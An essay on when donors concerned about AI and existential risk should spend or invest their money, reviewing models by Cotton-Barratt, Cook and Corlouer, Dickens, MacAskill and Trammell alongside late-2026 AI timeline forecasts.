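In 2014, Ord advised preparing first and doing most of the direct work later. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, accepted most of his reasons but pointed out that nobody knows how much time there will be before a danger arrives. Many of today's children will have time to work on a danger that is sixty years off, but only people already in a position to start can prepare for one that is five years off. An hour of work today is therefore a much larger share of all the work that will be done on an early danger than on a late one.

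A larger share matters because returns diminish. Suppose nobody can tell whether a problem needs ten years of one researcher's time or ten thousand. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds roughly the same chance of solving it. The benefit of one more year of work is therefore proportional to 1/x, where x is the total years of work people will do before the deadline. For example, the hundredth year of work adds ten times as much as the thousandth.

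Cotton-Barratt applied this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. "Early" meant within twenty years of 2015, and "late" the fifty years after that. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, estimated four ratios.

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early AGI to chance of late AGI | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
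| Relevance of today's work to the early problem, compared with the late one | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| All the work the late problem will get to all the work the early one will get | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done on the late problem to work already done on the early one | 3 | 1 to 10 |

The 1.5 reflects nearsightedness, which is less of a problem for the early danger. If today's work has no effect on how much work others do later, the value of an extra hour on the early problem, compared with an hour on the late one, is

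0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3.

Early AGI seemed less than a quarter as likely, yet preparing for it was worth about three times as much.

Cotton-Barratt doubted that today's work has no effect on later work, so he also tried the opposite extreme, in which work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. Adding 1 per cent to the total today then leaves it 1 per cent higher whenever the danger arrives, and that 1 per cent adds the same chance of success at any date. All that matters besides the odds is how cheaply one can add 1 per cent, and it is cheaper for the problem that has had less work so far. The comparison becomes

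0.22 × 3 = 0.66,

so work on the late problem is worth about half as much again as work on the early one. He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two results.

Neither result is firm. Using the lowest estimate for every ratio reduces the 3.3 to about 0.1, and using the highest raises it to 153. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that early and late scenarios deserve attention of a similar order, and that the models weakly suggested doing more for the early ones. The part of his argument that has lasted best doesn't depend on the numbers, and it is that a planner who prepares only for the most likely date ignores the dates for which nobody else can make up the shortfall.

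He also suspected that people avoid early scenarios for fear of embarrassment, which is a bad reason. If someone gives AGI a 1 per cent chance of coming soon, it almost certainly won't, and in hindsight the chance will look like zero. It is hard to ask anyone to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste. A researcher may prefer the distant version of a problem because it is less likely to embarrass her, and describe this preference as patience.

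### How fast should a fund spend?

Cotton-Barratt compared one hour of work with another, while *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) looks for a whole spending schedule. It models a single funder with about $4 billion for AI safety. Each year the funder spends some of the money on research and influence and invests the rest. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled people and safe models. Influence is how much control the funder has over how companies develop AGI.

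The stocks of research and influence both grow with spending, but less than proportionally. Doubling the research budget produces only about 1.23 times as much new research in a year, and doubling the influence budget produces about 1.15 times as much new influence. Both stocks also decay. Cook and Corlouer guess that influence loses half its value in 2.8 years, as staff move on and other companies take the lead. They also estimate that a dollar bought 60 per cent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, because more people were competing for it.

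In the model, research and influence together make up preparedness, and the chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. A little more preparedness helps a lot in the middle of the curve but hardly at all near either end. The funder doesn't know when AGI will come, so for every future year the model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives then by the chance that it goes well if it does. It reduces the product by 2 per cent for each year of delay, to allow for other catastrophes, and adds up the results. The best schedule is the one with the highest total.

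| Even odds of AGI by | Easy problem | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

The table shows roughly what share of its capital the fund should have spent per year, on average, from 2022 to 2030. "Easy" means a 25 per cent chance of success had AGI arrived in 2022, "medium" 10 per cent and "hard" 4 per cent. Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, were then spending at most 3 per cent a year.

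If AGI is close (top row), a harder problem calls for faster spending, because there is no time to save up. If AGI is decades off (bottom row), a harder problem calls for slower spending, because a fund on the flat lower part of the S-curve can do more by growing until it can afford to reach the steep part. Compared with spending a steady 4 per cent a year, the best schedule did 39 per cent better for a medium problem with even odds of AGI by 2030. For a hard problem with even odds by 2050, it did less than 2 per cent better, so a funder who believed in that case had little to lose from getting the timing wrong.

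### Would a late warning justify saving?

Many people who hold money back expect to know when to spend it. Cook and Corlouer therefore added what they call a fire alarm, a moment when the funder learns that AGI is a few months away and can spend some of her remaining money. A warning that let her spend a tenth of her money over six months improved the outcome by 36 per cent. In their results, it also raised the best rate of spending before the warning, though one would expect it to favour saving.

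Two of their assumptions may explain this. They expected last-minute money to buy very little research, with ten times as much money producing only about 12 per cent more. They also assumed that earlier work makes late work more productive, so a funder with twice the research in hand gets 1.23 times as much from the final months. A fire alarm is therefore more useful to people who already have research to build on. If competent AI systems could turn money into good safety research within weeks, the first assumption would fail, and saving for the end would look much better.

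The fire alarm result is also less certain than it looks. One reader, who had only skimmed the article, noticed that the value of spending after the alarm, relative to before it, seemed to depend on the units used for money, which would be an error. Cook replied that the main results assumed no spending after a warning. That is true, but the fire alarm result does include such spending, so the objection could still apply to it. In a simulation added a month later, money was as productive after the alarm as before it, and allowing late spending appeared to lower the best spending rate. Whether to save for a warning therefore depends on what money can buy in the final few months, and the figures for that are guesses.

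The model has other limits, most of which Cook and Corlouer state themselves. It has about forty settings, and they gave some of these no more than five minutes' thought. It leaves out research by people whom the funder doesn't pay, which they call its biggest weakness for anyone who expects AGI to take a long time. It also assumes that nothing the funder buys can delay AGI. It includes only one funder, whereas a real donor has to guess how others will respond to her spending. When the simulation drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges, the best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best was about 8 per cent until then and 6 per cent afterwards. These rates are well below 35 per cent but still above what donors were spending.

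Waiting also risks losing the money. The article, published on 24 October 2022, put the movement's wealth at $32 billion and, in its central estimate, had it growing by 20 per cent a year at first. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt on 11 November. A fund that was counting on his money had lost it within those eighteen days, though the danger from AI had come no closer.

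### A model in which saving wins

About a year after his first model, Dickens built one for AI in particular. In it, nobody knows when AGI will arrive or how much research will make it safe. Once a decade, donors choose how much to spend on research and how much to invest. If AGI is very unlikely in the coming decade, the best choice is to invest everything. With a 50 per cent chance of AGI within a hundred years, donors spend nothing for the first fifty. With a 50 per cent chance by about 2050, spending peaks at 3 per cent of their money a year. Even with a 50 per cent chance within ten years, the best rate is 5 per cent a year.

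These rates are much lower than Cook and Corlouer's, mainly because donors in Dickens's model can spend leftover money on good things after AGI if it goes well. A saved dollar can therefore be useful either before or after AGI. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, and the best plan was to spend a much larger share every decade. Two donors who agree on every forecast can therefore disagree about saving if only one thinks charity will still need money in a world with AGI.

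In an exchange with a reader, Dickens applied the same model to labour. He supposed that the field had 1 per cent of the workers it would need, that recruitment and training increased their number by 20 per cent a year, and that AGI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. Under these assumptions, the best plan was to spend all the time until 2050 building capacity and then begin the research. This plan carries a 50 per cent chance that AGI arrives before anyone has started work on making it safe. It comes out best because, with so few workers, the situation looks nearly hopeless if AGI comes early, so the plan prepares for AGI coming late. Dickens wasn't sure that he had modelled labour correctly, and Cotton-Barratt's argument that the first research is worth the most if early research is scarce gives a good reason to doubt the plan.

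### What the forecasts of late 2026 imply

All these models predate the current forecasts, and their inputs have changed more than their logic. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of that estimate. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

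Other forecasters are slightly more cautious. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year instead of treating it as one possibility. Earlier in the year, Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038.

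Forecasts of AI progress have been both too slow and too fast. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with eighteen months of progress and found nearly all of them too slow, including his own. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, did worse than AI experts. But the scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. Someone who plans around a single date should expect it to be wrong, and can't be sure whether it will be too early or too late.

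This rough calculation assumes that powerful AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, and that money for AI safety loses its use once it arrives. The date by which arrival has an even chance then determines that annual chance, and so how much a fund must gain from waiting a year to justify the delay. The third column is for a fund that learns nothing while it waits. The fourth is for the fund that has to choose between two projects, if its money doesn't grow.

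| Even odds by | Hazard rate | Return on money needed | Chance of choosing rightly needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2038 | 5.6% | 5.9% | 53% |
| 2033 | 9.4% | 10.4% | 55% |
| 2028 | 29% | 41% | 71% |

With Ord's median estimate, a good investment or a few useful hints could justify waiting another year. With Sentinel's date, the money would have to grow by 40% in a year, or the fund would have to learn enough to be right 70% of the time. A good trial that reports next summer could teach the fund that much, but a few hints could not. This calculation sets the standard for waiting too high if money keeps some of its value after powerful AI arrives, and too low if the hazard will rise.

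Cotton-Barratt's comparison changes as well. Even his growth model, which favoured work on late AGI, favours work on early AGI once early AGI is more than a third as likely as late AGI. Most of the forecasts above put it well over that threshold for any cut-off in the next decade or so. His other ratios also need updating, because people have done a great deal of work on early scenarios since 2015. The result therefore favours early AGI by less than the change in dates alone would imply.

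*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) gives a newer rule for how much of a charitable fund to give away each year if the money will stop mattering after the "singularity", the point at which AI transforms everything. If the date is known, the rule is to give equal amounts until then, which means 20 per cent of the starting sum each year if the date is five years away, or 10 per cent if it is ten. If the two dates are equally likely, half the fund is spent on each plan, which comes to 15 per cent a year for the first five years and 5 per cent a year for the next five. If the odds are spread over many dates, with a median of seven years, the rule gives about 20 per cent at first and less each year after that.

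This rule of thumb assumes that equal yearly gifts are the right aim, whereas Cook and Corlouer calculated their schedule from a model of what spending achieves. It also leaves out investment returns. One reply to *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* proposed assuming returns of 50 to 100 per cent a year from funds that bet on AI, and another answered that several years of spectacular returns are, if anything, a sign of worse ones to come. Still, the rule calls for much faster spending than his earlier model, which had donors spending 5 per cent a year given even odds of AGI in ten years. The new rule starts at around four times that rate, though its median date for AGI is only three years sooner. Most of the difference comes from the new assumption that leftover money is worth nothing.

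A donor who is unsure about timelines can usually act on a spending schedule that suits her uncertainty, and gains little by waiting for forecasters to agree. An extension of Cook and Corlouer's model considered two timelines, with medians of 2027 and 2039. A funder who was certain of the wrong one improved the outcome by 20 to 35 per cent by learning the right one and changing the spending schedule. But a small shift in the odds, say from 40 to 60 per cent in favour of the earlier date, hardly changed the best schedule.

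### Closing windows

An opportunity can disappear even if the world, the donor and her money are all still there. For example, a legislature may vote, a company may settle how it will test its models, or a gifted graduate may take a job in another field. The hazard rate for an act should include these losses. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger arrives this year and an independent 20 per cent chance that the opportunity closes, the probability that the act will still be possible at the end of the year is 0.95 × 0.8 = 76 per cent. The hazard rate is therefore 24 per cent, and most of it comes from the chance that the opportunity closes.

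*We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 appeal for funders who will back risky projects early, claims that a dollar given in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 cannot. It points to the American midterm elections, to an administration that was still forming its views on AI, and to young people choosing careers. The midterms are now over, so a gift can no longer help a candidate who stood in them. But fundraisers always have a reason to claim urgency, and some opportunities come back, as with the 2028 election. A donor deciding how much weight to give a deadline can ask what will be impossible after it, and whether a similar chance is likely to come before the danger does.

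Acting early isn't always better, as buying influence shows. If Cook and Corlouer are right that influence gets more expensive every year, a funder has reason to buy it soon. But if they are also right that it loses half its value in under three years, much of what she buys too soon will be gone by the time she needs it. A contact at an AI company, for example, is useful only while the contact works there and the company still matters. This decay matters much less to a funder who expects AGI in 2028 than to one who expects it in 2045.

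### Work that takes as long as it takes

More money can't speed up some kinds of work. Training a researcher takes years, and so does building enough trust between two governments that they let each other's inspectors into their data centres. Cotton-Barratt made the same point about persuading people to take up careers in AI safety, which he thought could take decades to produce results.

Delaying slow work may do harm long after the delay is over. Suppose a danger will arrive in one of the years from the fourth to the eighth from now, each equally likely, and a training programme takes four years. A programme begun today finishes in time if the danger arrives in the fifth year or later, which has an 80 per cent chance. One begun a year from now finishes in time only if the danger arrives in the sixth year or later, which has a 60 per cent chance. The delay reduces the programme's expected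 value by a quarter even though the danger could not have come during the year of waiting, so checking only whether that year is safe would miss the loss.

If the hazard is constant, a long lead time affects whether slow work is a good choice, but not whether to start it this year or next. A five-year training programme has about a 75 per cent chance of finishing in time if there are even odds of powerful AI by 2038, and about an 18 per cent chance if there are even odds by 2028. The programme is a sensible investment with the 2038 date, but with the 2028 date it would need to be more than five times as valuable, when finished, as work that helps immediately.

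Cook and Corlouer's second model covers skills, people, trust and some kinds of knowledge, which the community can let grow or use up on direct work that soon goes out of date. In this model, with even odds of AGI by 2040 or 2050, the community should have been using up no more than about 3 per cent of these resources a year, and with even odds by 2030, between 5 and 10 per cent. So the best plan in a model can be to spend money quickly but use people sparingly, if much of the money goes on training more of them. But Cook and Corlouer assumed almost no chance of AGI in the first few years, and they admit that any real chance that soon would have raised the early figures.

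Mowshowitz concludes from the same uncertainty that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it would fail with no fallback should the crucial events come later. A funder with enough money can pay experienced researchers to test today's models this winter and also pay for the first year of a doctoral programme. If she can afford only one, her choice depends on the date she expects. Putting off the doctoral programme until the date is clear could leave its students still in training when the danger arrives.

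## Are the best opportunities likely to lie in the future?

More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the neighbouring states at once because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". In 2011, the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history" and that the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous and decisive. People who give away money in 2026 because powerful AI may be close make a similar claim. MacAskill (2020) argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that such claims are probably false, and that people who want to do the most good should generally invest their resources.

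### What makes a time influential

MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much good a person living then can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly, as opposed to investing it. This depends on both opportunities and knowledge. A hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but had little influence in this sense. "Investing" includes putting money in a fund and spending time to increase the number of people who share one's aims, so it is close to capacity building.

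The definition leaves out investment because MacAskill wants to compare investing with spending. At 5 per cent a year, $1 becomes about $17,000 in 200 years, an example also used in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument. If the fund grows one percentage point a year faster than the world economy, its share of that economy also rises sevenfold over the same period. And if civilisation could last for billions of years, acting two centuries late gives up very little of the future. MacAskill therefore favours investing unless today's opportunities are good enough to outweigh this growth.

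### The base-rate argument

His main reason for doubting that they are runs as follows.

1. If humanity survives and settles other stars, a vast number of people are still to come, perhaps a trillion trillion.
2. Before looking at any evidence, a person should think herself equally likely to be any of the people who will ever live.
3. Her prior probability (the probability before the evidence) of being among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion. Even with only a hundred trillion people, it is one in a hundred million.
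4. The evidence that our time is special is much too weak to overcome odds like these.

Raising the claim's probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten requires evidence about ten million times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. A randomised trial that just passes the usual significance test provides a factor of about three, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. In 2020, MacAskill saw only informal arguments for the claim. The case is less informal now because the AI forecasts of late 2026 rest partly on measured rates of progress, but nobody has measured how long the effects of this decade will last.

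He also finds the claim that we are among the most influential people ever "fishy". If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, if we seem to be this influential, it may be most likely that we have reasoned badly. The present is easier to picture than the year 2500, and people who want more done about extinction have a motive to exaggerate the danger.

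MacAskill accepts that our time is unusual. Humanity still lives on one planet, where a single group can influence everyone, and the economy is growing at a rate that cannot last. If it grew at 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10¹⁹ economies of today's size for every atom in the galaxy. In an earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), these considerations raised his probability that the answer is yes to between 0.1 and 1 per cent, figures he called "very made-up". He added that even 0.1 per cent might justify spending a good deal on present risks.

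### Which prior?

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that the argument assumes humanity will have a long future, which is in doubt. Parfit thought our time decisive because humanity might not survive it. Under MacAskill's wording, someone who knew she lived at the hinge of history would also know that humanity was going to survive, so she would have no reason to work on preventing extinction.

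If we instead assume only that the *expected* number of future people is huge, the prior changes. If N is the number of people still to come, in millions, counting those now alive, the probability of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N over possible futures, E(1/N), and not 1/E(N). Short futures contribute most to that average. A 10 per cent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last would alone contribute 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure. This probability is still small, and it comes from futures in which a long-term fund would have no future people to help.

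In comments on the 2019 version, Ord objected to the prior. Some events, such as extinction or the permanent triumph of one set of values, can happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out a later one. Ord argued that the prior should therefore decline over time instead of staying level. He illustrated this with Laplace's rule, by which an event that has not happened in n periods has a 1 in n + 2 chance of happening in the next. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a chance of 1 in 2,002 for the coming century. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive today, so the coming century is a much larger part of history when measured in lives. On that measure the chance is about 5 per cent, or 2.5 per cent with the variant of the rule that Ord prefers.

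MacAskill replied that the same rule would have given the first human being a 50 per cent chance of being the strongest person ever. Ord said he would not use it for qualities like strength when the total number of people is known. He also admitted that the rule's simplest form, counted in centuries, leaves only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that the decisive event would not have happened already. This does not undermine his more modest claim that the prior should decline at some rate. MacAskill was sympathetic to giving earlier people better odds, but not to Ord's rate of decline.

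Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, thinks that MacAskill has located the surprise in the wrong place. If humanity has a long future, it is astonishing that we should be among the first hundred billion or so people. But perhaps a tenth of those people are alive now. Given that we are so early, living in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising again. And early centuries have an obvious claim to influence, because a small population on one planet may invent the means of destroying itself before it invents adequate protection. (Shlegeris also showed that the 2019 wording implied a chance of extinction of about one in a billion per century. MacAskill changed the wording, so that objection no longer applies.)

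Shlegeris's most useful point for a donor is that the prior counts against saving too. Someone who can invest $1 now and leave $17,000 to a wiser age has a far better opportunity than almost anyone born later. If we should distrust any reasoning that implies we are exceptional, we should distrust this reasoning too. MacAskill avoids a contradiction because his definition of influence excludes investment. But a donor can't use the prior to dismiss urgent opportunities and then ignore it when she calculates her returns from saving.

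### Does growing knowledge favour later donors?

MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't depend on a prior, is that later people should be more influential than we are. He observes that influence has risen over time, mainly because people have learned more, and he expects knowledge to keep growing.

An educated European in 1600 believed in witches who could summon storms, and had no idea how long humanity might last. Most of us would rather that person had passed money on to us than tried to improve the far future directly. Even in 1970, nobody had described nuclear winter. MacAskill expects our descendants to find similar gaps in our knowledge, including our knowledge of ethics. If we have a 60 per cent chance of using some money well and they have an 80 per cent chance, we should pass it on to them, other things being equal.

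MacAskill argues that this doesn't justify waiting forever, because learning will eventually slow down and every generation that waits leaves less of the future to influence. At some point the losses from waiting will exceed the gains.

One of Mogensen's two replies is that MacAskill never makes clear what counts as investment. He counts time spent recruiting altruists, yet seems to treat lasting changes in a society's values as direct spending. A donor who pays for a university course on existential risk could be investing or spending directly, and the historical trend depends on how such donations are classified.

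The other reply is more damaging. Even if direct spending does more good each century than it did in the last, the good that people can do by investing may rise just as fast. Suppose the two have always been equal. Then they are probably equal today, and the trend gives no reason to save. A donor in 2026 needs to know whether spending or investing does more good in 2026, which she can't learn by comparing 2026 with 1600.

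### Only the times within reach matter

Suppose MacAskill is right that the most influential people are yet to be born, and suppose they will live in the year 9000. A donor whose fund can't last beyond 2100 can't save her money for them. If 2027 is the best year to spend before her fund runs out, she should spend then, even though 2027 is far from the most influential time ever.

MacAskill responds by narrowing his claim to the next thousand years. He still thinks it unlikely that we, out of everyone who will live in that period, can do the most good with a unit of resources. But the shorter period makes the base-rate argument far weaker. A donor choosing among ten centuries, with no idea which is best, should give this one a 10 per cent chance. Evidence nine times as likely if this century is the best as if it is not would raise that to 50 per cent. If she would hold the money for at most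 three decades, the present decade starts with a one-in-three chance of being the best. Ordinary evidence about AI, politics or the state of a field can easily outweigh priors like these.

The narrower claim doesn't settle what to do either. If a given sum does 10 per cent more good today than it will in ten years, today is the more influential time. But a fund that safely earns 5 per cent a year will be 63 per cent larger by then, so waiting does more good.

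Saving for later also requires the fund to survive. MacAskill leaves the yearly risk of extinction out of his measure of influence and treats it as a separate discount, so the claim that later people will be more influential doesn't account for the chance that a fund never reaches them. With a 1 per cent chance of losing everything each year, a fund has about a 13 per cent chance of lasting 200 years, and the expected value of the original $1 falls from about $17,000 to about $2,300. At a yearly hazard rate of 5.6 per cent, which corresponds to even odds of powerful AI by 2038, $1 saved for AI safety has an expected value of 17 cents after 200 years.

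### The case for waiting centuries

The economist Philip Trammell has done the most to develop patient philanthropy on this timescale. In episode 73 of the *80,000 Hours Podcast* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), he points out that money grows about a thousandfold in a century at 7 per cent a year, the average historical return on American shares. A donor who spends today needs a reason strong enough to outweigh that growth.

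Trammell thinks patient people can buy claims on the future cheaply because most others care little about it. A hundred-year lease on land costs about 90 per cent of the price of owning it outright, so a patient buyer can pay the remaining 10 per cent to own the land forever after the lease ends. Something similar applies to charity. In the simplest cases of the model in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021), impatient funders pay for everything early and patient ones pay for everything later. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) concludes that, on standard assumptions, patient funders should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

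This division of labour works only if impatient funders cover the early needs. Governments spend readily on a pandemic once it has started but much less on preventing one that may never come, so a patient donor to pandemic prevention can't assume that somebody else will fund the work for the next ten years.

Some long waits have succeeded. Benjamin Franklin left money to Boston and Philadelphia to grow over two centuries, and in 1990 the cities received $5 million and $2.3 million respectively, according to *Investing to give*, a report from the donor organisation Founders Pledge. But Franklin's money is famous partly because it survived, so donors can't use it to judge how often such funds fail.

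### Objections to a very long wait

A war, a revolution or a hostile government could destroy or seize a fund. Spreading the money over several countries would help, and Trammell says that his argument allows for a significant risk of seizure every year. He is right that growth can compensate for some losses, but only while the return exceeds the yearly risk of losing the fund. *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge*, a 2020 plan for what became the Patient Philanthropy Fund, says that Founders Pledge expected to stop investing if its estimate of that risk rose greatly, if changes in the law or markets made investing much less attractive, or if it found an extraordinary opportunity that nobody else would fund.

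The fund's purpose may also go out of date. Wiblin and his colleagues give the example of the Rhodes Scholarships, which were originally for men only. Lam (2019), in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, compares letting the wishes of the dead bind the living to giving the dead a vote in every future election, even though they can learn nothing new. Founders Pledge responded by defining the aim very broadly, as benefiting all sentient beings as much as possible, whenever and wherever they live. That leaves room for moral progress, but it also lets trustees justify almost anything, including never spending the money.

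The law restricts patient philanthropy less than some critics think. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, repeats the philosopher David Thorstad's claim that the practice is illegal in most Western democracies. But in Britain and the United States, at least, a charitable fund can last indefinitely. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Dead billionaires whose foundations are thriving today can thank Henry VIII* explains that charities are exempt from the old rule against controlling property long after one's death. American private foundations do generally have to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year, which would use up the whole return in the $17,000 example. However, *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, an essay in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, argues that the law encourages charities to save even when the need is great, because their tax advantages grow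 more valuable the longer the money stays unspent.

A fund that grows for long enough could become a political problem. Bouchard calculates that $10 billion growing at 7 per cent a year would reach $8.68 trillion in a century, and is nearly certain that governments would ban such funds before they grew so large, or that the funds would otherwise help bring about rule by the rich. That is too confident for a guess about the next century, but the objection is serious, because a fund small enough to be tolerated may also be too small to justify the wait. When Wiblin asked about one group taking control in this way, Trammell agreed that it was a risk for anyone who doesn't share that group's values, but answered that people who don't save leave the future to those who do. This gives everyone a reason to save, but it doesn't reassure people who would rather no foundation had so much power.

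Inside Philanthropy (2021) adds that investors who look only for the highest return can do harm in the meantime. A fund meant to reduce existential risk would undermine its own purpose if the companies it owned increased that risk.

Good opportunities may also become more expensive. In Bouchard's example, $10 billion given to GiveWell's recommended charities today saves at least 1.8 million lives. If the poorest countries are as rich in a century as the United States is now, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million, and the $8.68 trillion that the original sum would have grown to would save only 1.16 million. Trammell replies that he never claimed that waiting a hundred years is best. His argument requires only that, until patient funders control a large share of the money, there is some future date when giving would do more good than it does today. This is a fair defence of the theory,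 but it doesn't help trustees much, because they could hold the money for any number of years and still say that the right date was ahead of them.

### What a claim about a better opportunity has to specify

Trammell's response to COVID-19 shows how to make such a claim more definite. He thought it unlikely that patient funders should spend more on the pandemic, since most of the damage would come within a few years and governments were already willing to pay. In his view, they should wait until they were rich enough to make a larger difference to similar crises, or until a crisis came with unusually long-lasting effects. The second condition at least specifies the kind of crisis they are waiting for, though it gives no date.

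For a wait of a few years, a donor can be more exact. Suppose she is saving for pandemic prevention and says that a parliament will revise its law on synthetic DNA in three years' time. She expects a dollar spent on expert advice to do twice as much good then, because legislators ignore the subject between revisions. Her money earns 5 per cent a year, and she sees a 10 per cent chance each year that the opportunity disappears. Compared with 1 for spending today, waiting is worth

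1.05³ × 0.9³ × 2 ≈ 1.7,

so she should wait. If a dollar would do only 1.1 times as much good during the revision, the result is 0.93, and she should spend it now.

A colleague can check every part of this case for waiting. The colleague can ask whether the revision is scheduled, who will hold the money until then and whether they can release it quickly, and why the donor expects it to do twice as much good. Her estimate should account for other donors, because if they are all saving for the same revision, there may be more money than the experts can use. She should also be able to say what would show her that the opportunity isn't coming. If she says only that there will be better chances later, or that humanity may have billions of years ahead of it, all of these questions remain open.

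If the hazard is high, a longer wait needs a larger advantage to justify it. A donor might save for twenty years at the same 5 per cent return, with money that becomes useless once powerful AI arrives. For waiting to break even, a dollar spent on AI safety in 2046 would have to do about 1.2 times as much good as one spent today if there are even odds of powerful AI by 2038. With even odds by 2033 the figure is 2.7, and with even odds by 2028 it is nearly 400. MacAskill's own recent advice, to save for a period of fast AI progress, involves a much shorter wait and specifies when to spend.

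## Should donors worried about AI save their money or spend it now?

In the summer of 2026, MacAskill argued that large donors who take powerful AI seriously should invest most of their money now and spend it during an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI systems do much of the world's research and progress becomes extremely fast. He made the case in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought podcast episode in which he and his colleague Tom Davidson informally discussed unfinished research. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply from Manifund, a platform where donors find projects to fund, reports that a draft of his has such donors giving 5 per cent of their current charitable budgets before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks they should give 30 to 50 per cent.

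Both figures are for large donors. MacAskill thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, presumably because a charity can use an extra $5,000 without hiring anybody.

### The case for saving

MacAskill expects AI to multiply the value of some investments, plausibly ten to a hundredfold, and thinks share prices don't yet reflect this. A tenfold rise over three years is a return of about 115 per cent a year, far above the 41 per cent that would justify waiting another year if powerful AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028.

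MacAskill also rejects the assumption behind the 41 per cent figure, that money for AI safety loses its use once powerful AI arrives. He thinks most charitable money will do more good during the intelligence explosion than before it. On his view, the hazard is only the chance that powerful AI arrives *and* makes the money useless, perhaps through a catastrophe or because events move too fast for donors to act. With even odds by 2028, the chance of arrival is about 29 per cent a year. If one arrival in five would make the money useless, the hazard rate is about 6 per cent, and a good ordinary investment roughly covers it. If four in five would, the hazard rate is about 23 per cent, and the money has to grow by 30 per cent a year. A donor's estimate of that fraction can matter more than her estimate of the date, and nobody has a good estimate of the fraction.

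His other main reason is that a charity whose budget grows tenfold today can't quickly find ten times as many good researchers, or people to manage them. AI systems that fully replaced human staff would remove this limit. MacAskill also expects a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains", when AI can think at little cost but large institutions haven't yet adapted. A donor could then buy AI research on biological defence, computer security, interpretability (working out what goes on inside an AI system) or neglected subjects such as population ethics.

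### When everyone's investments grow

Manifund accepts that AI investments may do very well, but points out that other future donors own them too. Suppose a donor has $1 billion to give this year, which would be half of all the funding in her field. If she waits, it may grow tenfold to $10 billion. But people with shares in AI companies are waiting to give $100 billion a year, and if their shares also grow tenfold, they would have $1 trillion a year to give. Her contribution would then fall from 50 per cent of the funding to about 1 per cent.

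Her share would fall just as far if nobody's investments grew at all, instead of growing tenfold, because the fall comes from the $100 billion a year of new giving. That figure looks high. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a July 2026 discussion, Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, put the charitable wealth of Anthropic's donors and the OpenAI Foundation at perhaps $400 billion. (The foundation is the charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.) He thought that spending 10 per cent of it a year, or $40 billion, was "not a crazy assumption". The political theorist Rob Reich replied that wealthy people have usually given only 1 or 1.5 per cent a year. Much of the money will also go to other causes, such as global health.

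The table shows the donor's share if she waits, assuming that all the money in her field grows tenfold. If she gives now, her share is 50 per cent in every case.

| New giving in her field each year, at today's prices | Her share if she waits |
|---|---|
| $100 billion, as in Manifund's example | 1% |
| $40 billion, if donors spend 10% of $400 billion | 2% |
| $5 billion, if they spend about 1.25% | 14% |
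| $0.5 billion, if a tenth of that reaches her field | 40% |

Giving now is better in every row, but by a factor of about fifty in the first and only 1.25 in the last. In the last case, the donor should wait if she expects to choose much better next year or to invest much better than other donors.

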